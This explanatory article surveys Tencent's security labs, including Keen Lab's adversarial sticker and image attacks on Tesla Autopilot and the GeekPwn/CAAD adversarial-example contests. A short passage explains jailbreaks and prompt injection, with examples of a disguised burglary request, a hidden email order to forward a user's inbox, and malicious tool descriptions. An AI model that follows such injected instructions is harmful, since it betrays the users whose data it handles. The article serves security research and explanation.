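# Tencent's Keen, Xuanwu and Zhuque security labs: from adversarial attacks to language-model security

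## What are the Keen, Xuanwu and Zhuque labs?

Tencent is a Chinese internet company, best known abroad for the messaging app WeChat and for video games. It also employs several teams of security researchers, who look for weaknesses in software and devices before criminals find them. Keen Lab became known for hacking cars and Xuanwu Lab for finding flaws in browsers and phones, while Zhuque Lab works on the security of artificial intelligence. A fourth group, Blade Team, is also relevant here. Tencent also builds its own family of large language models, Hunyuan, whose newest versions are called Hy for short. It is easy to document the security teams' skill but much harder to establish how much of it reached Hunyuan.

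### The four teams

Tencent Keen Security Lab says it began in January 2016, growing out of Keen Team, a research group that already had a reputation. It says it works on operating systems for computers and phones, applications, cloud computing and the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices with a network connection. By 2016 its members had won titles four years running at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into current products for prizes. The lab's account of itself names no founder or head, only a researcher called Wushi, whom the Pwnie Awards, the security community's own prizes, nominated in 2015 for lifetime achievement. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* traces the team's work on connected vehicles to 2015, before it had its present name. That work led to remote attacks on Teslas in 2016 and 2017 and, in 2019, to experiments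 in which stickers on the road steered a car on Autopilot into the wrong lane.

Xuanwu's origins are less clear. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *腾讯玄武实验室安全动态推送* (2016), a digest of security news with one-line summaries in Chinese, has an issue from 30 June 2016, so the lab was active by then. The lab's website lists neither a founding date nor a head. The lab has published studies there of flaws in WinRAR, Adobe's PDF reader, Apple's operating systems and the privacy apps of the five largest Android phone makers. More recent pieces cover the browsers that AI companies run on their servers to read the web, the risks of letting AI agents write code, and Atuin, the lab's own AI system for security tasks.

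Zhuque is the youngest of the three labs and the only one devoted entirely to AI. Tencent set it up in 2019 under its Security Platform Department, according to the lab's *About Us* page. It works on the security of language models and AI agents (programs in which a model acts through tools instead of only replying), the use of AI in security work, and the detection of AI-generated content. Its main products are AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source platform for testing AI systems, and a detector that estimates whether a person or a machine made a text or image. Its people are also easier to identify than those of the other two labs, because *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AI-Infra-Guard, lists their roles. Yong Yang heads the Security Platform Department and started the project, Xing Zheng heads the lab, and Huiyu Wu leads the project day to day.

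Blade Team comes from the same department. Hu Po (胡珀), known online as lake2, led the team at the end of the 2010s. He was also a director in the Security Platform Department and the first head of Tencent's Security Response Center. His undated slides, *IoT + AI + 安全 =？*, from 2018 or later, credit the team with finding serious flaws in Amazon and Xiaomi smart speakers and several in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and with demonstrating an attack on smart buildings. The slides also list contest demonstrations as far back as 2014, though Hu may be counting work that members did before the team had a name. By 2021 the team's technical leader was Bo Zhang, who also worked on the system that detects intruders in Tencent's own networks, according to the *Bo Zhang* page of Black Hat, one of the main security conferences.

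### Where they sit, and who builds Hunyuan

Zhuque and Blade Team therefore share a department. Keen, by contrast, describes itself as part of "Tencent Security", and Xuanwu's researchers sign as members of the "Tencent Security Xuanwu Lab", though "Tencent Security" may be more a brand than a department.

Tencent's departments belong to larger business groups. Its *Data Security* statement describes a dedicated security team in the Tencent Engineering Group that protects the company's products and services. The statement does not name the team, but the description fits the Security Platform Department, so Zhuque and Blade Team probably belong to the Engineering Group. No comparable statement places Keen or Xuanwu in a particular group.

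Hunyuan's chain of command is easier to see, at least at the top. On 17 December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old who had come from OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) places the post under the CEO's office, reporting directly to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. Yao also speaks for the model's developers. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* describes a two-hour question session that the Hunyuan team, including Yao, held on Reddit on 21 November 2026. Neither article identifies the business group Hunyuan's engineers belong to, which may well be the same as Zhuque's. But Yao's published reporting line does not run through Yong Yang's department, so we can't assume that the people who attack AI systems at Tencent have a say over the people who train them, or that the two cooperated in a particular case without evidence.

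### Did one lab grow out of another?

Keen fooled a car's vision system in 2019, the year Zhuque appeared, but there is no evidence in the record that Keen passed its expertise to the younger lab.

The only staff move that can be traced was within a single department. The Hack In The Box security conference's *HuiYu Wu* page places Wu at Blade Team and lists AI security among several interests, along with more than 60 vulnerabilities found in two years. Black Hat's *Huiyu Wu* page still places Wu there around 2019. By June 2026, a Huiyu Wu was leading Zhuque's AI-Infra-Guard. The name, employer and subject all match, so this is almost certainly the same person, which links Zhuque to Blade Team rather than to Keen.

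Some continuity of ideas also supports this. Hu's slides divide the security problems of AI into weaknesses in the algorithms, flaws in the software components the algorithms depend on, and misuse of the technology. Years later, Yang and colleagues also separate attacks on the model from attacks on the software around it, though they add layers for tools and for the behaviour of agents. The resemblance is only suggestive, since anyone who studied the subject might make the same distinction.

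Xuanwu moved into AI with its own staff. Guancheng Li and Zheng Wang wrote its white paper on AI web crawlers. According to Black Hat's *Guancheng Li* and *Zheng Wang* pages, both worked at Xuanwu in 2024, Li on software, connected devices and AI, and Wang on browsers and the Linux kernel. Browser research applied readily to crawlers, because a crawler is a browser running in a data centre.

The former Keen member whose career path is public, the Pwn2Own winner flankerhqd, left Tencent and built the security team at the shopping platform Pinduoduo. One person's career is weak evidence. A better sign is that none of the 42 works in the reference list of Zhuque's 2026 report appears under Keen's or Xuanwu's name.

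The teams therefore appear to have developed in parallel, with a real link only between Blade Team and Zhuque. However, researchers could easily have moved between teams without leaving a public trace. Many of them publish under handles such as riusksk or Xbalien, and Zhuque's list of contributors includes two former members known only as Ronin and Rsin.

### How a security lab works

The teams do share a routine. It starts when a researcher finds a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend. Hu's slides give the example of phones that unlocked for a photograph of their owner. Until the maker learns of such a flaw, it is called a "zero-day", because the maker has had zero days to repair it. The researcher reports it privately, waits for the repair and only then publishes, a practice usually called responsible disclosure. Publishing earlier would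 show thieves the method while every customer still had the faulty version.

Keen's researchers found that they could remotely change a Mercedes-Benz car's interior lighting and put images on its dashboard screen. The lab gave Daimler, the manufacturer, the technical details of every vulnerability. Daimler's security team immediately confirmed the vulnerabilities and began fixing them, and Keen thanked the company in its published account.

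The researchers are rewarded with credit for the flaws they find. A known vulnerability usually gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and the product's maker thanks the finder by name in its notice. Tencent's Security Response Center keeps a list of such credits from 2009 to 2022, with the finder, the product, the type of flaw, the CVE number and often the maker's notice. The oldest entry is a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player that lake2 (Hu Po) found in July 2009. The list has six TensorFlow flaws under June 2018, four credited to Bo Zhang and two to riusksk. Researchers also get credit for conference talks. Keen, for example, first showed its remote takeover of Autopilot at Black Hat in 2018. Zhuque advertises acknowledgements from NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft on its page.

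Judging the labs' AI work by public credits favors weaknesses found in other people's products. Every entry on the list from 2009 to 2022 concerns such a product. If a Tencent researcher found a weakness in Hunyuan and a colleague fixed it, no outside maker would issue a notice. The absence of public credits for work on Hunyuan is therefore weak evidence that no such work took place.

The routine also depends on the finder and the maker agreeing on what counts as a flaw. When Keen used a doctored image to switch on a Tesla's wipers, the software misclassified the image but had no hole in the ordinary sense. Tesla replied that the trick was not "a safety or security issue" and offered no fix.

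### Attacks on AI systems

Such an image is an adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, to make a machine-learning model misread it. For example, a few marks on a stop sign can make a car's camera mistake it for something else, even though any driver would still obey it. Hu's slides give figures from a standard collection of traffic signs, with 43 kinds of sign, about 39,000 training images and 12,000 test images. The best recognition network of the time identified 99% of the signs correctly, but only 50% after small changes that did not stop people from recognizing them.

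Red teaming means deliberately attacking one's own system, or a client's, to find its weaknesses. A shop red teams its guards when it sends an employee in disguise to try to steal stock. In AI, the testers may be people, but increasingly they are other programs, as in Zhuque's AI-Infra-Guard.

Two attacks on language models are easy to confuse. One is the jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids. For example, someone asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's house, is refused, and then asks for a scene in a novel where a burglar explains the job in detail. The jailbreak succeeds if the scene contains working instructions.

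In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user, who is usually the victim. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email when one message contains an order, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the attack has succeeded. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent's tools create the same vulnerability. Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model trusts, so a malicious author can write instructions into it.

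Neither attack suits the old routine especially well. A software maker can often close a vulnerability with one update. Yang and colleagues treat resistance to jailbreaks statistically, in terms of how often jailbreaks succeed and under which disguises. A lab can report a success rate and the model's maker can lower it, but the maker can seldom remove the weakness completely.

Frontier risk refers to a scale of harm, not a technique. It covers severe harm from highly capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a loss of human control over the system. A chatbot that lets an untrained person shut down a hospital's computers would qualify, but one that insults a customer would not. Tencent has begun to describe its own models in these terms. When it announced Hy4 in November 2026, it named cybersecurity and biological safety as its focus. Chang (2026) reported in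 *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company had limited the model's cybersecurity training data to make misuse less likely.

### From Keen's cars to Hy4

- **2015:** Keen's researchers begin work on connected cars.
- **January 2016:** Keen Team becomes Tencent Keen Security Lab. In the same year Tencent opens a separate AI research lab, according to the business school IMD.
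- **2016 and 2017:** Keen attacks Tesla cars remotely and reports the flaws to the company.
- **June 2018:** Tencent researchers receive credit for six flaws in TensorFlow.
- **2018:** Keen demonstrates a remote takeover of Tesla's Autopilot at Black Hat.
- **2019:** Keen misleads Autopilot's vision system, and Tencent founds Zhuque Lab.
- **September 2023:** Tencent unveils Hunyuan.
- **4 September 2025:** Tencent Zhuque Lab presents AI-Infra-Guard, now open source, as a quick check on AI systems.
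- **17 December 2025:** Yao Shunyu becomes Tencent's chief AI scientist.
- **Late February 2026:** Tencent Xuanwu Lab publishes its research on "ghost dependencies", a supply-chain risk that arises when AI agents write software.
- **April 2026:** An article by Zhuque, *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), introduces Blue Team Bot, a group of AI agents that hunts for flaws.
- **June 2026:** Zhuque publishes its technical report on AI-Infra-Guard.
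- **28 August 2026:** Tencent (2026) releases a preview of Hy4 with open weights, which means that anyone may download the model's parameters and run it.
- **4 November 2026:** Tencent (2026) launches Hy4 itself and promises system cards, published accounts of how a developer tested a model.
- **20 November 2026:** Tencent releases the weights of the finished Hy4 together with a safety evaluation card, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

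## How did Keen Lab mislead Tesla's Autopilot?

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers the car within its lane and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver stays responsible and must watch the road. Keen Lab's March 2019 white paper describes three experiments on it. An image on a television screen switched on the windscreen wipers of a dry car, small stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane, and the researchers steered a Tesla with a video-game controller. The wiper and lane experiments deceived the car's neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules, while the steering experiment was an ordinary computer break-in.

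### From the cameras to the steering

Tencent Keen Security Lab used a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software release 2018.6.1. The researchers had already found a way to take full control of the Autopilot computer. They used that access on their own car to feed images into the software and read the results. The finished image or stickers work on a victim's Tesla without anyone hacking into the car.

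Autopilot gets most of its input from three cameras with normal, narrow and fisheye views. The software first compresses the brightness range of their raw 1280 by 960 pixel images to suit its neural networks. The networks turn each image into numbers, such as the likelihood that a spot belongs to a lane line. Keen's researchers were surprised to find that one large network did most of the jobs, from tracking cars to finding lanes. Other code filters out false detections, maps the surroundings and chooses a steering angle. A final program sends that angle to the power steering over the CAN bus, the internal network that links the car's components.

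The code that chooses the steering angle receives only the results of the earlier steps, not the pictures. The researchers didn't need to alter it, because a wrong detection would be enough to turn the wheel.

### Switching on the wipers

Many cars detect rain with a small optical sensor, which registers how drops on the glass change the light it receives. Tesla used the fisheye camera instead. A small, separate neural network estimates the probability that the windscreen is wet from the camera's image, as a number between 0 and 1. The software starts the wipers if this number passes a threshold, which the researchers put at about 0.25, and also takes the driver's sensitivity setting into account.

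The researchers wanted to raise this "rainy score" on a dry windscreen. They could submit a picture and read the score, but they could not see how the network calculated it, because Tesla had compiled part of the network into private code. Security researchers call this a black-box setting, as opposed to a white-box one, in which the attacker can inspect the model. The usual black-box methods were too slow because every trial in the car took at least a second. One method estimates how the score responds to small changes all over the picture, which takes a huge number of trials. Another trains a copy of the network and attacks the copy.

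They settled on particle swarm optimisation, a search method that assumes very little about the thing it searches. It went like this:

1. Generate 50 random patterns of faint noise, each the size of the camera picture.
2. Add each pattern to the picture and let the car's network score the result.
3. Shift every pattern part of the way towards the best version of itself so far, and part of the way towards the best that any of the 50 has reached.
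4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

Each trial took a second or more, so one round took most of a minute. The test picture's score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the researchers could hardly tell the altered picture from the original. When they loaded the altered picture into the Autopilot computer, the wipers started at high speed.

So far the attack was only digital. An attacker on a street cannot change every pixel a camera records, so the team confined the noise to a patch. The score fell but stayed above the threshold. However, the team could not reproduce the patch's exact shape and brightness in the real world.

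To account for distortion from the lens and lighting, Keen Lab tested candidate pictures through the car's own camera. The team showed each picture on a screen in the camera's view, let the car photograph it, and used the resulting score to choose the next one. Scattered black and white dots raised the score very little, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-graphics pattern that resembles stone or rippling water, worked well. Shown on a television, it had the same effect as water sprinkled on the windscreen. The team suggested that an attacker could use a roadside display or the advertising screens in the rear windows of Chinese taxis, but the demonstration used a television, which by Tesla's account stood directly in front of the windscreen.

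### Hiding a lane line and inventing one

In its lane tests, the team first tried to make a real line disappear from the network's output. They matched each line in the output to its place in the camera image, then used search algorithms to alter only the line and its immediate surroundings. They ruled out blinding the camera or covering the line because any system would fail under those conditions. Heavy noise erased the left-hand line from the output, but lighter noise barely changed the result.

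They then put patches around a real line on the ground, and the car's central display showed only the line on the right. This was the smallest change they had managed, but they thought a driver would notice it. They concluded that lane recognition was robust, and that an attacker would struggle to disable it on a moving car with discreet markings. They guessed that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and half-hidden lines.

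That strength suggested the opposite attack, because a network that can detect a lane line from a few worn fragments may also detect a false one from a few added marks. When the researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane line with high confidence.

Next, the researchers pasted stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. The car was in Autosteer, the Autopilot mode that keeps it in its lane. Its software treated the stickers as a continuation of the line it had been following. Halfway across, the software mistook the centre line of the road ahead for the right-hand edge of the car's lane, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

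Press accounts, such as InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, usually describe three stickers on the road. The white paper's picture has three squares, but its text says the road test used "some small stickers" and doesn't give their size, the car's speed or the number of attempts. This is enough to show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

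Some of those gaps closed two years later. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a joint study by Keen Lab, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Pennsylvania State University, returned to the same model of car with the same software. Placing stickers by trial and error is slow, so they described a marking by a few measurements, such as its length, width, brightness and distance from the car, and had a computer search for the best combination. Each candidate *x* received a score:

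*S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x)*

The score is the total strength of the false line in the network's output, divided by the total brightness the marking adds to the road across the pixels it covers. A high score means a faint marking produced a strong false line. Keen Lab compared five search methods, and particle swarm optimisation again found the best scores.

The best stripe on the first test picture was 1 centimetre wide and 92 centimetres long, nearly 14 metres ahead of the camera. It was only 12 steps brighter than the road on a scale of 255. The method also found a working stripe on four other pictures, including one of a dim underground garage and one of a dirty corner. It worked best on clean ground, with scores of 579 and 563, compared with 108 for the dirty corner.

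In physical tests, Jing and colleagues put white stickers 1 centimetre wide on the ground, using either one of 1.5 metres or two of 40 centimetres. The car detected a false line in both bright and dark conditions, and straight stickers worked better than slanted ones. At a crossroads, with Autosteer on and nobody touching the controls, the car swerved 5.1 metres to the left and continued in the oncoming lane. Its average speed was above 40 kilometres per hour.

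This evidence is much better than the white paper's, but the car still ran software from early 2018, so the experiment cannot show whether Tesla's later versions had the same weakness. The researchers also call the stickers nearly invisible, but they base this on a brightness formula and their own impression rather than a trial with drivers.

### Steering by gamepad

In the gamepad experiment, the researchers exploited flaws in the car's software to take over the Autopilot computer remotely, without relying on the cameras. They then sent it steering commands from a phone connected to the gamepad. They had full control of the steering when the car was parked or travelling at high speed with adaptive cruise control on. In another mode, their control worked only up to about 8 kilometres per hour.

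This result is the most alarming of the three to watch, but it reveals the least about AI, because the same break-in would have been just as serious in a car whose Autopilot used no neural networks. A software update can fix the break-in, but no single update can remove the lane network's sensitivity to small marks, because the car relies on that sensitivity to follow worn lane lines.

### Tesla's replies

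Tesla responded to the gamepad finding by saying that it had fixed the main vulnerability with a security update in 2017 and released another update in 2018, both before Keen reported this research. It added that it had never seen a customer affected. This is consistent with Keen's account, which acknowledges that Tesla had fixed the break-in the lab showed at Black Hat in 2018.

Tesla's dismissal of the wiper experiment is also mostly fair. The company pointed out that the automatic setting was still in beta and that drivers could switch to manual. Wipers that run on a dry windscreen are a nuisance but seldom a danger. A picture that kept the wipers off in heavy rain would matter more, but Keen did not attempt this.

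Tesla replied that the lane experiment was "not a real-world concern", since a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. According to InsideEVs, Tesla praised the skill behind the report but paid nothing for it under its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual" in a tweet reproduced by The Register (2019). Tencent was a Tesla investor at the time, as Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* noted. The experts in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* thought that the experiment raised real safety concerns, but that it fell outside the kinds of attack the field normally considers.

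Tesla made two claims in its reply. One was that nobody would do this. That may be true of most people, and someone who wants to cause a crash has cruder ways to do it, but the experiment didn't test people's motives. The stickers are cheap, and placing them takes no technical skill once someone has worked out where they go.

The other claim is that the driver would step in. Jing and colleagues argue that the driver wouldn't have time. They calculate that the car needs only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres off course, while drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. But they worked out the 0.918 seconds from the car's speed instead of timing the swerve, and the figure can't be right. Moving a car 5.1 metres sideways in that time takes an acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is stronger than gravity and more than ordinary tyres can grip. At 3 metres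 per second squared, already a sharp swerve, the move takes about 1.8 seconds. An alert driver would then have roughly half a second left to correct it, and a distracted driver would have no time.

So Tesla is right that a driver can override the system, but "easily" is an overstatement. Drivers may also not be paying enough attention, and Jing and colleagues point out that people are likely to watch the road less closely when the car is steering. When the researchers reported their results, Tesla confirmed that the stickers could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan to fix the problem.

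### What later attacks add

Other researchers had fooled vision systems with physical objects before Keen did. MIT Technology Review noted in its report on the experiment that Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, had used stickers to make a stop sign register as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. Keen extended this kind of attack to a car on sale to the public, without knowing the inner workings of its software, and showed that a mark on the ground could lead to a turn of the steering wheel.

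Later studies cast more doubt on whether drivers could react to such attacks in time. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes how a road patch made to look like dirt misled OpenPilot, an open-source system that steers a car much as Autopilot does. In tests on recorded motorway driving, the car left its lane within 1.3 seconds, while drivers take an average of 2.3 seconds to react. That one-second gap nearly disappears with the faster reaction times that Jing and colleagues cite.

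The 2020 version of *Dirty Road Can Attack* reports that the attack succeeded in over 95% of cases, in substantially less time than an average driver needs to react. The 2021 version (Sato, Shen and colleagues) adds that the attack caused a collision every time in its test scenarios, even with automatic emergency braking.

The dirt patch requires white-box access to the system and a good deal of work on the road. Keen's stickers, which create false lane lines, are less effective but much easier to put down. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares the two attacks and considers the vulnerability to false lines more severe for that reason. It also mentions another team that misled a Model S at night with lane lines projected from a drone.

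Other attacks did not put markings on the road. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reported that researchers got a Tesla to speed up using a strip of electrical tape. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that used shaped screens on private land, so that sunlight passing through them cast a bright stripe within a shadow on the road. A car with a Comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that owners install themselves, left its lane on a real road. Unlike Keen's study, this one also tested whether people noticed the pattern, and 83.6% of participants did not.

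These results establish that an attacker can plan ways to make camera-based lane-keeping systems fail, and that the problem was not limited to one Tesla. They do not show how likely such an attack is or how current cars perform.

The 2019 experiment also showed where a defence might go. The lane network did its job by finding a line, and the fault lay as much in the later steps, which did not check whether the line made sense. The lab argued that a car able to recognise the oncoming lane would have ignored a marking that led there. Jing and colleagues made further suggestions, including rejecting lines far thinner than real ones, comparing the camera's result with radar and satellite positioning, handing control back to the driver when a line looks abnormal, and adding doctored pictures to the training data. However, a model trained on such pictures may still be fooled by a different trick,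 and the shadow study found that filtering the camera's input gave only limited protection.

### Keen's other car research

Tesla had been much more responsive when Keen reported conventional flaws. After the lab remotely attacked a Model S in 2016, Tesla sent out an update within ten days, according to *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus*. It also introduced code signing, which stops a car from running software that lacks the maker's digital signature. In March 2019, the month of the Autopilot paper, Keen reported two flaws in the Model S's Wi-Fi module, which it later described in *Exploiting Wifi Stack on Tesla Model S* (Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2020). Tesla fixed them in a release later in 2019, according to CnTechPost (2020).

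Other carmakers reacted in much the same way. Keen spent just over a year on BMW's cars and found 14 vulnerabilities, seven of which received CVE numbers. Some let an attacker remotely send commands to the car's internal systems. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *New Vehicle Security Research by KeenLab* (2018), the lab reported its findings on 25 February 2018, BMW confirmed all of them within two weeks, and the first fixes went out over the mobile network in April. BMW also gave the lab a research award, and two BMW employees contributed to *0-days & Mitigations*, the detailed paper that Cai, Wang and Zhang presented the following year.

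Tencent Keen Security Lab's next study, *Experimental Security Assessment on Lexus Cars* (2020), describes how researchers broke into a 2017 NX300 over Bluetooth without the owner having to do anything. They reached the car's internal network and could use it to make the car perform unexpected physical actions. Toyota (2020), which owns Lexus, credited the lab with finding the vulnerability. According to the entry on JVN, a Japanese database of software vulnerabilities, Toyota also stated that driving, turning and stopping were not affected. The two accounts could both be true if the physical actions involved functions such as doors or lights, but the lab withheld the details while Toyota worked on repairs.

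Keen Lab began its Mercedes-Benz project in March 2020 and published its report in May 2021. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Find Exploitable Bugs in Mercedes-Benz Cars* reports five vulnerabilities, four of which let an attacker run code on the car's systems remotely. Daimler was already fixing some of them when it confirmed the findings in January 2021, according to Tencent Security Keen Lab's *Experimental Security Assessment of Mercedes-Benz Cars* (2021).

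None of these later projects with carmakers involved attacking a neural network. The clearest continuation of the Autopilot work on AI is the August 2021 study by Jing and colleagues. Its co-author Shi Wu, by then head of Keen Lab, is probably the researcher known as Wushi. Autovista24's *Mercedes collaborates with Tencent on car IT security* quotes a statement in which Wu listed AI among the lab's areas of expertise, alongside connected cars and cloud computing.

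No later car study by Tencent Keen Security Lab has turned up, but that is weak evidence that the work stopped. In the Chinese version of its Autopilot announcement, the lab said it offered its skills to makers of connected cars and other devices, and work for clients may never be published.

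## What did hacking contests add to adversarial machine learning?

GeekPwn, a Chinese hacking contest with the same roots as Tencent's Keen Lab, expanded from ordinary products to artificial intelligence. In 2018 it ran a competition in which some programs doctored photographs and others tried to recognise what they showed. Researchers could then test a defence against attacks its makers had not chosen.

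### From GeekPwn to GEEKCON

Wang Qi founded the hacking contest GeekPwn and also ran KEEN, the Shanghai company behind Keen Team. GeekPwn has run since 2014, according to Cyware's *GeekPwn* page, and had held eight sessions by 2018. Vice's *Meet the Keen Team* lists Microsoft and Google as clients of the team and says both companies took part in GeekPwn.

The contest doesn't seem to have moved to Tencent when Keen Team did. In May 2016, four months later, KEEN still organised the Macau edition, and GeekPwn's announcement of the results called Wang its chief executive. Tencent was later a partner, and some of its researchers competed. In 2019 two researchers from its Mobile Security Lab broke into three brands of Android phone on stage, installed and ran an app on them, and read their location, according to a live report on the Kanxue security forum.

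By 2018, GeekPwn contestants could attempt a task set by the organisers or bring their own, according to Huanqiu's *全球顶尖黑客大赛GeekPwn2018喊你去拉斯维加斯* (2018). In its first AI session, in 2017, GeekPwn counted an attack that used AI as successful if the target malfunctioned or leaked information. One example was a synthetic voice that got past a voice lock "with high probability", a wording that gave the judges a lot of discretion. After the contest, the organisers reported the flaws to the products' makers.

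The security research company DARKNAVY started GEEKCON, the successor to GeekPwn. The name had changed by 2023, since a team's biography on GEEKCON's website mentions a result from that year. GEEKCON's committee gives awards for research effort, technical breakthroughs and innovation, and requires contestants to follow responsible disclosure.

### The 2018 competition

Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher, introduced adversarial examples to GeekPwn in 2016. He showed how faint changes to a photograph of a panda led an image classifier to label it a gibbon. TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), which GeekPwn sponsored, describes the demonstration and announces the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). Goodfellow, by then at Google Brain, directed the competition with his colleague Alexey Kurakin and Dawn Song of Berkeley.

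CAAD closely followed the format of a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017 for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Both had three tracks. In the untargeted track, an attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label. In the targeted track, the classifier had to give a particular wrong label the organisers had picked. Entrants in the defence track submitted classifiers meant to resist both kinds of attack.

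The contestants handed in programs, and the organisers ran them as follows:

1. Give every attack program the same secret set of photographs.
2. Let it alter them within a fixed limit. In CAAD, no pixel value could move by more than 32 steps on a scale of 256.
3. Have every defence program label every altered photograph.
4. Award points to the attacks for wrong labels and to the defences for right ones.

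The attackers could not examine the defences or test images on them, so they relied on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one neural network to fool others too. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the share of images that transfer ranges from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the networks and the data.

CAAD allowed changes of up to 32, double the 2017 maximum, which made attacks easier. But attack programs had about one second per image instead of five, although they ran on a faster processor.

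### How the scoring worked

In 2017 a defence's score was its average over all attacks:

*average score = correct labels / (number of attacks × number of images)*

CAAD used a stricter rule for defences, which Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, call "all-or-nothing":

*all-or-nothing score = images labelled correctly under every attack / number of images*

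Suppose one defence faces three attacks on four photographs:

| Photograph | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Correct under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | right | right | right | yes |
| Clock | right | right | wrong | no |
| Bus | right | wrong | right | no |
| Parrot | wrong | right | right | no |

The defence gives 9 correct labels out of 12, so its average score is 75%, and it also scores 75% against each attack. Only the dog is labelled correctly under all three attacks, so the all-or-nothing score is 25%. The all-or-nothing score better reflects the position of someone defending a real system, because an attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work.

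In the 2017 contest, the winning defence, from Tsinghua University's TSAIL team, correctly labelled 95.3% of the attacked images on average but only 11.8% under the most effective attack against it. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, came 24th.

A defence's all-or-nothing score can't exceed its score against the strongest single attack, so TSAIL's could not have been above 11.8% in 2017. Xie and colleagues later tested the same defence against five of the best attacks from that contest, using CAAD's larger perturbation limit, and it scored 0.04%. Some of that drop comes from the larger limit rather than the all-or-nothing rule.

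### The winners and their methods

*CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) explains how the three researchers' team won both attack tracks and came third in defence. They first entered TSAIL's winning attack from 2017, which improves an altered image step by step. To meet the new time limit, they cut the steps from ten to seven, and they placed seventh in a practice round.

For the untargeted track, they switched to a neural network trained to turn any photograph into an adversarial example, so the slow work was done before the contest started. The network had been trained for changes of up to 16 steps, so they doubled its changes to reach the limit of 32. In their own tests, it fooled TSAIL's 2017 defence on every image, compared with 69.9% for the older attack.

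The targeted track was harder, because images that push one network towards a chosen label seldom do the same to another. The step-by-step method calculates how to change each pixel to bring the network closer to that label. Sharma and colleagues blurred these changes, so that neighbouring pixels changed in similar ways, and randomly resized the picture between steps. With ten steps, this raised the success rate against TSAIL's defence from zero to 62%. They said nobody understood well why the blurring helped so much.

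Their defence kept only four brightness levels per colour channel, to wipe out small changes, and added random noise. A change of 32 steps can still push a pixel into the next level, and their own attack still beat this defence most of the time. They had noticed that the attack usually made classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle", so they set the defence to give its second choice whenever its first was that label. Its accuracy against the attack rose from 23.8% to 42.0%. The team acknowledged that this worked only because they knew the attack. It was a sensible way to win points, but it would not help against a different attacker.

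Xie and colleagues won the defence track with a method that generalised better. They used adversarial training, in which a network trains on doctored images that a program keeps generating against it as it learns. They also added filters inside the network to suppress the false signals that doctored images cause. Their entry scored 50.6% against 48 unknown attacks. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry scored below 10%.

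Most of the gain probably came from adversarial training. In the test where TSAIL's defence scored 0.04%, a network with adversarial training but no filters scored 43.1%, and adding filters throughout the network raised this to 49.5%. Training comparable networks took 38 to 52 hours on 128 graphics processors. Adversarial training without filters also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 78.9% to 62.3%.

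### Fooling a face-recognition service on stage

GeekPwn also held a live version of the contest in Shanghai on 24 October 2018, where teams attacked and defended in front of an audience. Cihang Xie and Yuxin Wu, who had helped design the winning defence, won this as well. Their images made Amazon's celebrity-recognition service identify the host, Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger.

This result is stronger than the online scores in one respect, because the target was a commercial service and the pair presumably had no access to its inner workings. But GeekPwn's announcement (2018) doesn't give a limit on the changes, the number of attempts or the confidence of the match. It also doesn't specify whether the service received an uploaded file or a live camera picture. The difference matters because anyone who edits a file controls every pixel, whereas Keen's researchers had to get their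 pattern past a Tesla's camera, which blurred away some of their designs.

A team called Blade received a special mention at the same event. GeekPwn lists Tencent among the competitors' employers, so this was almost certainly Tencent's Blade Team. Blade Team's department set up Zhuque Lab the following year, so the contest is one of the few visible links between Zhuque's forerunners and adversarial machine learning.

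### Robots, agents and Tencent's own contests

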